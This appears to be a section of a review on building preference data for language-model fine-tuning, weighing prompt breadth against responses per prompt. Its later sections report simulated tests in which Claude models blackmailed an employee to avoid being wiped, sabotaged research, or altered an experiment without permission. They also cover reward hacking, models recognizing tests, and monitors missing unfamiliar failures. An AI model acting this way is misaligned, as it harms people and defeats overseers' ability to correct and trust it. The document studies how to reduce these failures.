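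The budget represents the work of human annotators, but a public reward model scored all the responses, including the original pairs, and its scores replaced the human labels.

The researchers tuned OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta, with preference ranking optimization, which trains the model to favour the best response over all the others, then the second-best over those below it, and so on. A second, larger reward model scored the tuned model's responses to test prompts from HH-RLHF.

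| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Score | Score with an eighth of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24,000 | 53.78 | 50.13 |
| 3 | 16,000 | 54.67 | 50.76 |
| 4 | 12,000 | 55.30 | 52.28 |

Four responses per prompt also beat two when the researchers used LLaMA 7B, and when they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on only the top-ranked response. GPT-4's comparisons of responses from the LLaMA models produced the same ranking. Song and colleagues suggest that a few prompts are enough to bring out what a model can already do, while more responses per prompt give it a clearer signal.

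Adding prompts also helped, but less than adding responses. With 12,000 prompts and two responses to each, OPT scored 52.78. Doubling the number of prompts raised the score to 53.78, while doubling the number of responses per prompt instead raised it to 55.30.

More responses per prompt help partly for reasons that have little to do with variety. The best of four responses is usually better than the best of two, so the model has better text to imitate. SFT uses only the best response, yet with the full budget OPT's score under SFT rose from 52.63 with two responses to 55.06 with four. Four ranked responses also form six pairs, so 12,000 prompts provide 72,000 comparisons, three times as many as 24,000 prompts with two responses each.

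The test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the experiment shows how to divide a budget when users make requests like those in the dataset. It can't show what happens on tasks the dataset lacks.

### A formula for prompt diversity

Song and colleagues also proposed a measure of prompt diversity, because a new prompt may largely repeat old ones:

$$d = r_{\text{unique}}\cdot m^{\,p}$$

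Here *m* is the number of prompts, and r_unique is the number of distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens (roughly, words) in the prompts divided by the total number of pairs. An exponent *p* below 1 makes each additional prompt count for less. The researchers set *p* to 0.5, which gives the square root of *m*.

The four prompts "write a poem", "write a letter", "write a song" and "fix my code" contain eight word pairs, but only six are distinct because "write a" occurs three times. That gives r_unique = 0.75 and *d* = 0.75 × √4 = 1.5. Copying all four prompts doubles *m* but halves r_unique, so *d* falls to 1.06.

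Replacing "write a song" with "translate this menu" brings the number of distinct pairs to seven and raises *d* to 1.75. Replacing it with "compose one song" has the same effect, even though the task is unchanged, because the formula, like the filter in *Self-Instruct*, measures variety in wording.

The researchers tuned models on between 1,500 and 36,000 prompts and found that reward scores rose almost in a straight line with *d*. A line based on the number of prompts alone had about four times the squared error. This is weak evidence that diversity drives performance, because the samples came from one dataset and differed mainly in size. Scores level off as a dataset grows, and *d* is designed to do the same. The researchers chose *p* empirically and also describe searching for the value that makes the line fit best.

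Testing the effect of diversity requires changing it while keeping the number of prompts the same. Song and colleagues did this once, adding 6,000 prompts from HH-RLHF to an existing 6,000. They chose the new prompts either at random or for sharing few word pairs with prompts already in the set. The second method raised *d* from 18.86 to 19.75, meaning the share of distinct word pairs rose from about 17.2 to 18.0 percent. Across six comparisons, the change in score ranged from −0.44 to +0.87 and averaged +0.25, which could easily be noise. The second method barely changed the wording of the dataset, so a large effect was unlikely.

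### New prompts and repeated prompts in Tülu 3

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues collected responses to each prompt from several models. GPT-4o then rated the responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. The researchers used the response with the highest average rating as the preferred one and a randomly chosen lower-rated response as the rejected one.

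In one experiment, the researchers trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO) on larger and larger sets of unique prompts, and scores rose on several benchmarks. Each new prompt also added a preference pair, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more prompts from the effect of more data.

A second experiment increased the number of pairs without adding prompts. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, enough to form six pairs per prompt. Lambert and colleagues built sets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs, the largest containing nearly every possible pair. On average, training on the largest set worked about as well as training on the smallest, but it gave slightly worse results on the reading test DROP, the math problems in GSM8K and the chat benchmark AlpacaEval.

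Lambert and colleagues conclude that developers should invest in unique prompts and in mixing them well. The two experiments support new prompts over new pairings of old responses, but neither tests adding new responses to old prompts, the option that did best for Song and colleagues.

The researchers also compared 100,000 prompts the model had already seen during SFT with unseen prompts. The unseen prompts gave slightly better results. Both sets came from the same sources, so this gain probably reflects how new the prompts were to the model rather than how many kinds of task they covered.

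A much smaller test on sonnets had a similar result. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), 65 pairs that used unseen prompts raised a text-similarity score by 0.28 points, while 325 pairs built from 65 prompts brought no gain. The test used so few examples and found such a small difference that it adds little to the evidence from Tülu 3.

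### Why the two studies differ

Song et al. and Lambert et al. agree that more prompts help. They seem to disagree about whether more responses help, but they added different things. Song et al. added text that the model had not trained on, written by other models. Lambert et al. only rearranged four existing responses into more pairs, so the model saw the same text more often.

Another result from Tülu 3 supports this explanation. The tuned models improved when the researchers kept the prompts of existing datasets but regenerated the responses and ratings with their own pipeline. New responses to old prompts can therefore help on a benchmark suite too, although the ratings also changed here.

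The choice of models that write the responses also matters. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares two ways of making pairs for DPO. In the first, a language model ranks responses from many models. The second uses responses from two models of the same family and always prefers the larger model's. The two-model method did worse for every model family and size tested, and the researchers conclude that using varied models to write the responses is critical. A developer who asks the same model for a third and fourth response may therefore gain less than Song and colleagues did.

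The breadth of the datasets probably matters too. HH-RLHF consists of everyday requests and attempts to provoke a model, so half its prompts represent the rest fairly well. In the sampling formula, this means the variance between prompts is small, which favours collecting more responses to each prompt. Tülu 3's prompts range from chat to mathematics and code, so leaving out half of them loses more.

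Finally, the studies measured different things. A reward model can give a higher score for a better tone or a more complete answer, and a model can learn either from almost any prompt. Lambert and colleagues used benchmarks that include mathematics, code and factual knowledge, where a wrong answer gets no credit for a pleasant tone.

A developer whose prompts already cover what users ask for would probably benefit from collecting new responses from varied models. If the prompts leave out some kinds of task, new prompts are the better choice. The two studies are consistent with this advice, but neither tested both options on both kinds of dataset.

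### When another source lowers the average

Adding a source of prompts broadens a dataset but doesn't always improve the model. To choose the final data for Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues tried many combinations of sources. The table shows the average benchmark scores for some of them. The starting mixture had prompts from the SFT stage and two sets of prompts with explicit constraints, such as a word limit.

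| Sources | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting mixture | 61.59 |
| Starting mixture + Daring Anteater, a public dataset | 61.29 |
| Starting mixture + UltraFeedback prompts | 61.83 |
| Starting mixture + UltraFeedback + WildChat prompts seen in SFT | 62.27 |
| The previous row + WildChat prompts not seen in SFT | 61.55 |
| The 62.27 mixture + instructions written for imaginary people | 61.99 |

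Unseen prompts had done slightly better than reused ones in the direct comparison, but adding unseen WildChat prompts to the best mixture lowered its score by 0.7 points.

These differences are small, and some may be noise. The researchers list the best combination a second time with a score of 61.25. Unless one of the two rows is wrong, repeating the experiment with the same sources can change the average by a full point, as much as the whole spread in the table above.

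Instructions written for imaginary people improved the ability to follow precise constraints, so the researchers included them in the data for the 8-billion-parameter model despite the lower average score. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they left these instructions out and used the unseen WildChat prompts.

Adding prompts for a skill doesn't necessarily improve that skill. Lambert and colleagues made preference data from mathematics and coding prompts written for imaginary people. Neither set raised the scores it was meant to raise, and both slightly lowered the average score.

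Bernardelle and Demartini (2024), in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, got a much better result from combining sources. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three public datasets, separately and together, and compared each version with the untuned model on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions. They measured improvement as the tuned model's percentage of wins minus the untuned model's.

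| Data | Training examples | Average improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Capybara (conversations) | 6,048 | 4.9 |
| Orca pairs (questions and answers) | 10,320 | 3.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 50,880 | 7.6 |
| All three | 67,248 | 15.4 |

They attribute the gain to diversity, but the combined dataset is also larger than any of its parts. It is only a third larger than UltraFeedback, so size alone probably doesn't explain an improvement twice as large. Still, results varied considerably between repeated runs, and they did not test a combined dataset the same size as UltraFeedback.

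### Choosing harder prompts for reinforcement learning

Prompts for the reinforcement-learning stage need no human labels, so a developer can add millions of them cheaply. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) added 5 million prompts to an existing 1 million, covering mathematics, code, creative writing and other tasks, but saw no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

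The researchers traced the problem to the reward model, which scored each response against a reference. For reasoning tasks the reference was a known correct answer, and for other tasks it was the best of several responses from the SFT model. A score of 0.5 meant that the response was as good as the reference. Responses to about 90 percent of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but the researchers read them and found that many were worse than the references. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model overrated, a problem known as reward hacking.

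They therefore kept only the 10 percent of new prompts with the lowest scores, reasoning that these were harder and left less room for reward hacking. They adjusted the scores within each subject so that subjects that generally scored high would not disappear. Adding these prompts to the original million raised the overall score of their larger model, with about 150 billion parameters, from 34.0 to 35.1. Training on code and mathematics before other subjects raised it to 35.4. Human graders gave the final model 67.6, compared with 64.4 for the model trained on the original prompts alone.

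Performance fell when the researchers kept 20 or 50 percent of the new prompts instead of 10, even though the larger sets included the smaller one. The selection also changed how difficult the prompts were and how reliable their scores were, so the result doesn't show that breadth is harmful. A more accurate reward model might have made the other prompts useful too.

The low-score criterion also did not suit every subject. Adding back some of the mathematics and logic prompts it had excluded brought a further small improvement.

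Matching the prompts to the task can also help during reinforcement learning. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied these prompts. Prompts closer to a mathematics test improved performance on mathematics but had little or no effect on the average across all their benchmarks. In their experiments, the choice of these prompts mattered less than the preference data, the training algorithm or the reward model.

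### Isolating the choice of prompts

Most comparisons of preference datasets change the prompts, the responses and the labels at once. He, Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much each matters (*AIR*, 2025). They used DPO to tune the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model, and had Llama 3.1 70B rate responses from 0 to 9.

To choose prompts, He and colleagues collected five responses to each from different models and calculated the variance of the ratings. Prompts with a variance of 1.5 or less did best. These prompts also beat those that two language models had rated as top quality, by an average of 2.2 points. He and colleagues think that when all the responses are similar in quality, the model has to learn finer distinctions than whether a response contains an obvious mistake.

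The next table shows what happened when they made their changes one after another, with 14,000 pairs each time.

| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary preference data | 40.37 |
| Rating each response separately, not in pairs | 42.15 |
| Choosing better pairs of responses | 44.61 |
| Choosing prompts with low variance in ratings | 45.68 |

The choice of prompts added 1.07 points, a fifth of the total gain, but this figure could have been different if the researchers had made the changes in another order. Selecting prompts by their ratings also selects their responses, because the responses to a low-variance prompt are similar in quality. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of prompts, and He and colleagues did not report whether the selection changed the mix of tasks.

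Their advice seems to contradict that of Guo and colleagues, who got slightly better results from prompts with high preference variance. But Guo and colleagues measured variance among one model's responses, while He and colleagues compared different models. High variance between models may just mean that one of them is weak. Neither result shows whether a dataset should contain more kinds of task.

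He and colleagues did test one difference in the kind of prompt, comparing single requests with conversations of several turns. Training on conversations raised the second-turn score on MT-Bench by 0.7 but did not improve scores on single-turn benchmarks. This is consistent with the idea that a new kind of prompt helps mostly on tests that include it.

### Many prompts with unreliable labels

New prompts can help only if the preferences attached to them are reasonably accurate. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected preference pairs from more than 40 public sources to train reward models. In an early version, a model trained with 12 million additional unchecked pairs did no better than one trained only on their small starting set. When they filtered the pairs first, adding more kept improving the results. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000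 of the filtered pairs, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

The researchers then tested what made the filtering work. They started from a baseline that averaged 71.0 on reward-model benchmarks and added preference pairs that people had checked in three ways.

| Method of checking | Average score |
|---|---|
| People saw only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| People also saw a description of the task and what a good response needs | 72.1 |
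| People could also use search engines and language models, under a detailed protocol | 74.2 |

In a separate test, filtering by language models alone improved the score by only 0.1. Reversing the labels of rejected pairs and adding them back improved results further. The prompts and responses in those pairs were usable, but the labels were backwards.

This is strong evidence that label quality can matter more than the number of prompts, but weak evidence about breadth, because the researchers did not hold the mix of tasks constant. They also looked for new pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong, so they were choosing prompts as well as correcting labels.

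The comparison of 14 public datasets by Ivison and colleagues also shows that a dataset's size is a poor guide to how much it improves a model. They tuned Tülu 2 13B on each one separately, starting from an average score of 56.8. Half a million pairs from SHP-2, a collection from the web, raised the average to 56.9, while 61,000 from UltraFeedback raised it to 61.0. HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs raised it to 58.0, about the same as the 58.1 reached with 158,530 pairs from HH-RLHF.

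Training on votes from Chatbot Arena in 2024 lowered the average safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, as one might expect from voters who dislike refusals. People bring a wide range of prompts to Arena, but a model trained on their votes can still become less safe.

### What UM-190k added and removed

Djuhera and colleagues used their audit of open DPO datasets to build a better mixture. They kept only examples that had a good prompt and whose preferred response also scored higher under an independent reward model, and they removed duplicates. This left 170,000 examples, 37 percent fewer than in the Tülu 3 preference data. They then added 17,000 mathematics and coding examples. They also added 3,000 examples of information seeking and reasoning, for which they accepted prompts of only average quality.

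The table gives average scores on 14 benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both first tuned on Tülu 3's SFT data. One of the table's datasets contains only coding prompts.

| Preference data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Code only | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| Tülu 3 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| First mixture (170,000) | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| With more mathematics and code (187,000) | 55.4 | 61.6 |
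| With more information seeking and reasoning (190,000) | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The final mixture, UM-190k, beat the Tülu 3 data on all eight models tested, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The first version had done worse than the Tülu 3 data on two of them. The last 3,000 examples improved every model's average, though by less than 0.7 points.

Djuhera and colleagues attribute much of this to the mix of tasks, noting that strict quality filters had removed too many information-seeking and reasoning examples. But the shares they report can't all be right. Information seeking reportedly rose from 33.4 to 38.7 percent of the dataset when they added the last 3,000 examples. Even if all 3,000 were information seeking, its share would have risen by only about one point.

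The researchers also made the additions after seeing which benchmarks the first mixture did badly on, then tested the new mixtures on the same benchmarks, so the results may overstate how well the new mixtures would do on other tasks. UM-190k shows that a smaller dataset can beat a larger one, but not how much of the gain comes from breadth, because prompt quality, label accuracy and the mix of tasks all changed together. In separate tests, no single filter produced the full gain.

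The code-only dataset gives a clearer view of what narrow preference data can do. It had opposite effects on the two models' other skills.

| Benchmark | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (HumanEval) | 57.9 | 70.7 | 72.7 | 84.5 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 55.0 | 45.1 | 59.2 | 59.6 |
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 60.4 | 53.4 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
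| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.5 | 69.9 | 68.1 | 71.1 |

Both models improved greatly at code. Llama got worse at the other three tasks, while Qwen improved slightly on all three. The preference data and training settings were the same, so the difference must come from the models, including their pretraining. A developer who tested narrow data only on Qwen could easily conclude that leaving tasks out of the data does no harm.

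### Varying the mix without adding data

To measure the effect of breadth, researchers have to vary the kinds of task while keeping the amount of data constant. The Allen Institute for AI came fairly close to this when it built Olmo 3, a later family of open models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), adding data did not steadily improve DPO results, so the developers chose a total amount of data and adjusted the share of each kind of prompt within it.

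The developers started with 100,000 examples sampled almost evenly at random from their pool, which was a strong baseline. Mixtures they designed by hand, with different shares for each subject, beat it. However, raising the share of coding prompts lowered scores on coding benchmarks. The developers found this counterintuitive, and it is a further reason not to assume that a skill improves with its share of the data. As with UM-190k, they chose the final mixture by its results, so its advantage may partly reflect the benchmarks they used.

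*Forge* (2026) varies the number of tasks more directly, but in reinforcement learning on optimization problems, where a program can check and score each answer. Models trained on ten kinds of problem scored an average of 53.6 on tests of other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, while models trained on three kinds scored 53.0. The total amount of training data was about the same, with less than a third as much per kind when there were ten. The researchers call this a striking finding, but the difference is only 0.6 points, and the seven added kinds may have been more useful than the original three.

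No experiment on preference data seems to have made the same comparison. The comparison would need the same number of pairs in every condition, responses from the same models, labels from the same judges, and prompts of similar difficulty. Researchers would also have to repeat it with different selections of tasks, since otherwise they could mistake the effect of one especially useful task for an effect of variety.

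## Evidence from deployed models: safety training and the situations it covers

Experiments that compare sets of prompts mostly use small models and public benchmarks, but gaps in training prompts can also affect released products. Anthropic has described one such case in detail. The safety training for its Claude 4 models, released in 2025, consisted almost entirely of conversations, and the models misbehaved in tests where they worked as agents, using tools to pursue a goal.

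### Trained on chat, tested with tools

In one simulated test, a model with access to a company's email reads that an employee named Kyle plans to wipe the model and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the plan. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which introduced these simulations, reported that its researchers had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

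In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the same work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally encouraged the behaviour, training for other abilities might have done so, or safety training might have failed to cover some situations, leaving the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. They settled on the third explanation. The vast majority of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without tools. That had been enough while people used the models mainly for conversation, but agents account for a growing share of use.

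Two results support this explanation. When Anthropic ran a reduced version of its safety training on a smaller model, misbehaviour in the tests fell slightly and then levelled off. If the training had encouraged misbehaviour, the rate should have risen. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model treats such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way stories about AI often go.

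Neither result shows that the lack of tools in training was the main problem, because the tests also differ from ordinary chat in the goals they assign and the pressure they put on the model.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misbehaviour in three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) by training Claude Sonnet 4 on similar prompts. They had Claude invent tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, for example by sabotaging a competing system. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model passed up the opportunity and trained Sonnet 4 to imitate them. The average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

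They had also tried selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, but that worked even worse. They believe this model's scores were a poor measure of appropriate behaviour in agentic scenarios, much as other reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar prompts.

The researchers generated better responses to the same kind of prompt by adding an instruction to the system prompt, the text that sets up a model before the user's first message. They removed the instruction before training. The most effective instruction told the model to be open, to speak up against unjust rules and to leave final decisions to people. The resulting responses discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the opportunity, and training on them lowered the rate sharply, to about 3 percent.

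The researchers then built a dataset of requests for *difficult advice*, plain conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. The user asks for help with a reasonable goal that they could achieve by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude wrote and revised the requests, drafted a response to each, and rewrote the response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why.

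| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, responses with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice conversations achieved the same result as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, with one twenty-eighth of the text. It also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, where training on the test-like scenarios had not helped.

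However, the advice prompts did little by themselves. When the researchers left out the final rewriting of the responses, the rate was 19 percent, close to the 22 percent for the model with no additional training. Leaving out only the revision of the prompts raised the rate to just 2 percent, a difference from the full method that was within the margin of error. A developer who collected the same requests for advice but paired them with first-draft responses would have concluded that such prompts hardly help.

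The researchers used different procedures to produce the responses, so the comparison doesn't show that prompts unlike the test are generally better than prompts like it. The advice conversations also have more in common with the tests than their format suggests, since both are about whether to break rules or escape oversight for the sake of a goal. They differ in who faces the choice and in whether the model has to act or only give advice.

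Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can work better than only showing it good behaviour. The results for rewritten responses fit this view, though rewriting may have improved the responses in other ways too. Results from training on text that contains no requests also support the conclusion. In one experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The stories were not about blackmail, and many just described difficult conversations with users.

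### Tools that the model never needed

Anthropic also tested the effect of a wider range of settings. Kutasov and colleagues started with reinforcement-learning tasks that covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request with a short system prompt or none. They made new versions with tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described a situation in which helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable. The user's message stayed the same, and the tools were not useful for responding to it.

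Models trained on a mixture of old and new versions improved faster on the agentic tests. The paper's introduction says this training "substantially reduced" misbehaviour, while the results section calls the improvement small but significant. The second description is probably more accurate because it refers directly to the measurements.

The researchers present this as evidence that diverse training matters, but coverage could explain the result equally well, as with the general examples that improved instruction following in *Only-IF*. The agentic tests include tools and detailed system prompts, which most of the original tasks lacked. To separate the two explanations, researchers could vary the tasks just as much in ways unrelated to the tests, such as translating them into other languages.

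Whichever explanation is right, adding this kind of variety takes little work, because contractors don't have to think of a new task for each setting. A contractor can write one request for help with breaking into an email account, and a developer can place it in an empty chat, in a customer-service system or among the tools of a coding agent.

Progress on these tests has not solved the general problem. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training often fails to generalize well, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions unwanted behaviour outside simulations, including cyberattacks by AI on real people and systems. Gaps in the training prompts are only one possible cause of such incidents.

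### How far narrow training spreads

Safety training may generalize too little, but training on harmful examples can change a model's behavior on surprisingly distant tasks. Researchers discovered by accident that fine-tuning a model only on insecure code can make it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. Other researchers produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

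The spread is uneven, and Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that they could partly predict it before tuning. They ran the original model on the training prompts and on a set of test prompts, and recorded the network's internal activity as a list of numbers for each prompt. They then computed each test prompt's distance from the average of the training prompts:

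$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(h(x),\,\bar h_{\text{train}}\big)$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of numbers for the test prompt and *h̄*_train is the average list for the training prompts. When the two lists point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the distance is zero. The cosine falls as their directions diverge.

The test set had 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. After tuning, GPT-5.4 rated how evil each response was on a scale from 0 to 100. In 12 combinations of model and training data, prompts further from the training data got less evil responses. The rank correlation between distance and rating averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that ratings always fell as distance grew. Before tuning, the average was only −0.07, so the pattern came from the tuning.

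Distance probably predicts the response to a single prompt less well than this figure suggests. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which smooths out differences between prompts. They also reported results for the network layer with the strongest correlation, although the correlation held across many layers. In three of the four training sets, all but the insecure-code data, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

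Another experiment changed the form of the training data but kept its content. For example, the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as answers to people asking for advice. On ordinary questions, models trained on the code versions showed about half as much misalignment on average as models trained on the advice versions. The form of a prompt can therefore change how far the effects of training on it spread, even when its content is the same.

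This method appeals to developers of preference data because it needs no tuning. They could measure how far a sample of users' requests is from their dataset and collect prompts for the requests that training would otherwise barely affect. But Li and colleagues tested harmful behaviour learned from narrow datasets, and helpful behaviour may spread differently. A single average also suits a narrow dataset better than a varied one. If half the prompts are about emails and half are about code, the average may resemble neither, and a request for a friendlier email could look distant even though the dataset has thousands like it. Measuring the distance to the nearest group of training prompts might work better.

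It is unclear whether the method would have predicted the success of Anthropic's advice data. The model may represent conversations without tools and agentic tests as similar because both involve the same moral choice, even though they look very different to a person. Kutasov and colleagues did not report measuring how similar the model's representations are.

### The system prompt used in training

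The system prompt also influences how widely a behaviour spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tuned two small models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, to show four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users too readily, and cheating on coding tasks. They trained each behaviour separately under each of 15 system prompts, some of which assigned the model a persona, to produce 120 tuned models.

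For each one, they calculated how much more often the behaviour occurred under the training prompt than under others:

$$\text{narrowness}=B_{\text{training prompt}}-\text{average of }B_{\text{other prompts}}$$

where *B* is the rate of the behaviour. If a model mentions goblins in 90 percent of responses under its training prompt and in 30 percent under the others, its narrowness is 60 points.

Behaviours spread further when the training prompt put the model in a state close to its default, as measured from its internal activity before tuning. For instance, behaviours trained under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while those trained under some other prompts had little effect elsewhere. Distance from the default state correlated with how narrowly a behaviour spread, at 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

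Zhao and colleagues also tested whether changing the distance would change the spread. They first used general web text to train a model to respond under a playful system prompt as it would by default. When they then taught it a behaviour under the playful prompt, the behaviour spread further than it had without this initial training. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for excessive agreement and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers controlled the distance.

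They explain these results with a default persona that influences the model's behaviour under every system prompt, so training that changes it also affects the other personas. Li and colleagues reject the idea that emergent misalignment is a change of persona, because they found no link between distance and evil responses when they prompted a model to adopt an evil persona. The disagreement is partly about what a persona is. Both studies found that measurements made before tuning help predict where its effects will appear.

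Safety training under the default prompt may help a behaviour spread to other personas without making it spread to other kinds of work. This could explain why such training spread best in Zhao and colleagues' tests, while Anthropic's plain chat tasks did not work well for agents. Zhao and colleagues mostly changed the system prompt and asked for the same kind of response, whereas Anthropic's tests also changed the task, the available actions and the model's goal.

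### When the training data resemble the test

Suppose a developer finds that a model misbehaves in agentic tests and adds similar situations to its training data. The training then covers more situations, but the tests become less informative. A test shows how a model handles unfamiliar situations only if developers keep the tested situations out of training.

For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 22 percent of all dangerous situations, and the tests represent a tenth of them. Training on copies of the tests cuts misbehaviour in that tenth to 1 percent and changes nothing else. The developer's tests show a fall from 22 to 1 percent, but the overall rate has fallen only to 19.9 percent.

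Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic, where Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on test-like scenarios. In situations far from its training data, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The two models differ in other ways, but the experiments on Sonnet 4 suggest the same pattern. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes the danger as evaluations gradually becoming less informative.

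The problem is worse when a model can recognize tests. The speaker in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on models' internal workings, recalls that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent for misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations but had recognized that it was being tested. In the original blackmail study, a model misbehaved more when its output described the situation as real. Training on thousands of invented dilemmas could plausibly teach a model to recognize similar ones, although Kutasov and colleagues did not test this.

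One answer is to widen the training data without imitating the tests, as the advice conversations, documents and stories did. The tests therefore still measured whether good behaviour carried over to a different kind of situation. However, they were not completely independent of the training, because Kutasov and colleagues used them to compare many versions of their datasets. The data they ended up with may suit those tests particularly well. The broader automated assessment is a useful check on this.

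Training a model against a safety test can also improve its behavior in situations the test doesn't cover. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of failure, including deception and excessive agreement. For each, they had AI agents develop training methods to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also reduced failures on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against and in longer simulated conversations. All ten failures were already understood well enough to have public benchmarks, so the results are weaker evidence about dangers that nobody has thought to test.

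Developers can also keep writing new tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new scenarios in which leading models misbehave and found cases of sabotage, help with fraud and false labelling of data. In one scenario, an AI company plans an experiment that the model has objected to. Claude Opus 4.5, which never blackmailed anyone in the older tests, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team. The researchers were looking for failures and developed this scenario partly on Opus 4.5, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in real use. The result does show that a model with a perfect score on one set of agentic tests can still take unauthorized actions in another.

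Monitoring can't fully make up for gaps in training, because the models that detect misbehaviour have gaps too. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that detectors often missed kinds of failure absent from their training data. Adding a check for unfamiliar conversations raised the share they caught only from 39 to 45 percent.

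Training a model directly on a test situation is sometimes worthwhile, even though that situation can no longer serve as a test. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one trick for getting around a model's safeguards. If a developer knows that users will encounter a dangerous situation, leaving it out of training to preserve a test would put those users at risk. The developer can train on that situation and hold out others, much as OpenAI kept some customers' prompts entirely for testing InstructGPT. The held-out situations need to be of a different kind, since testing a model on the same blackmail story with new names would show little about how it handles fraud.
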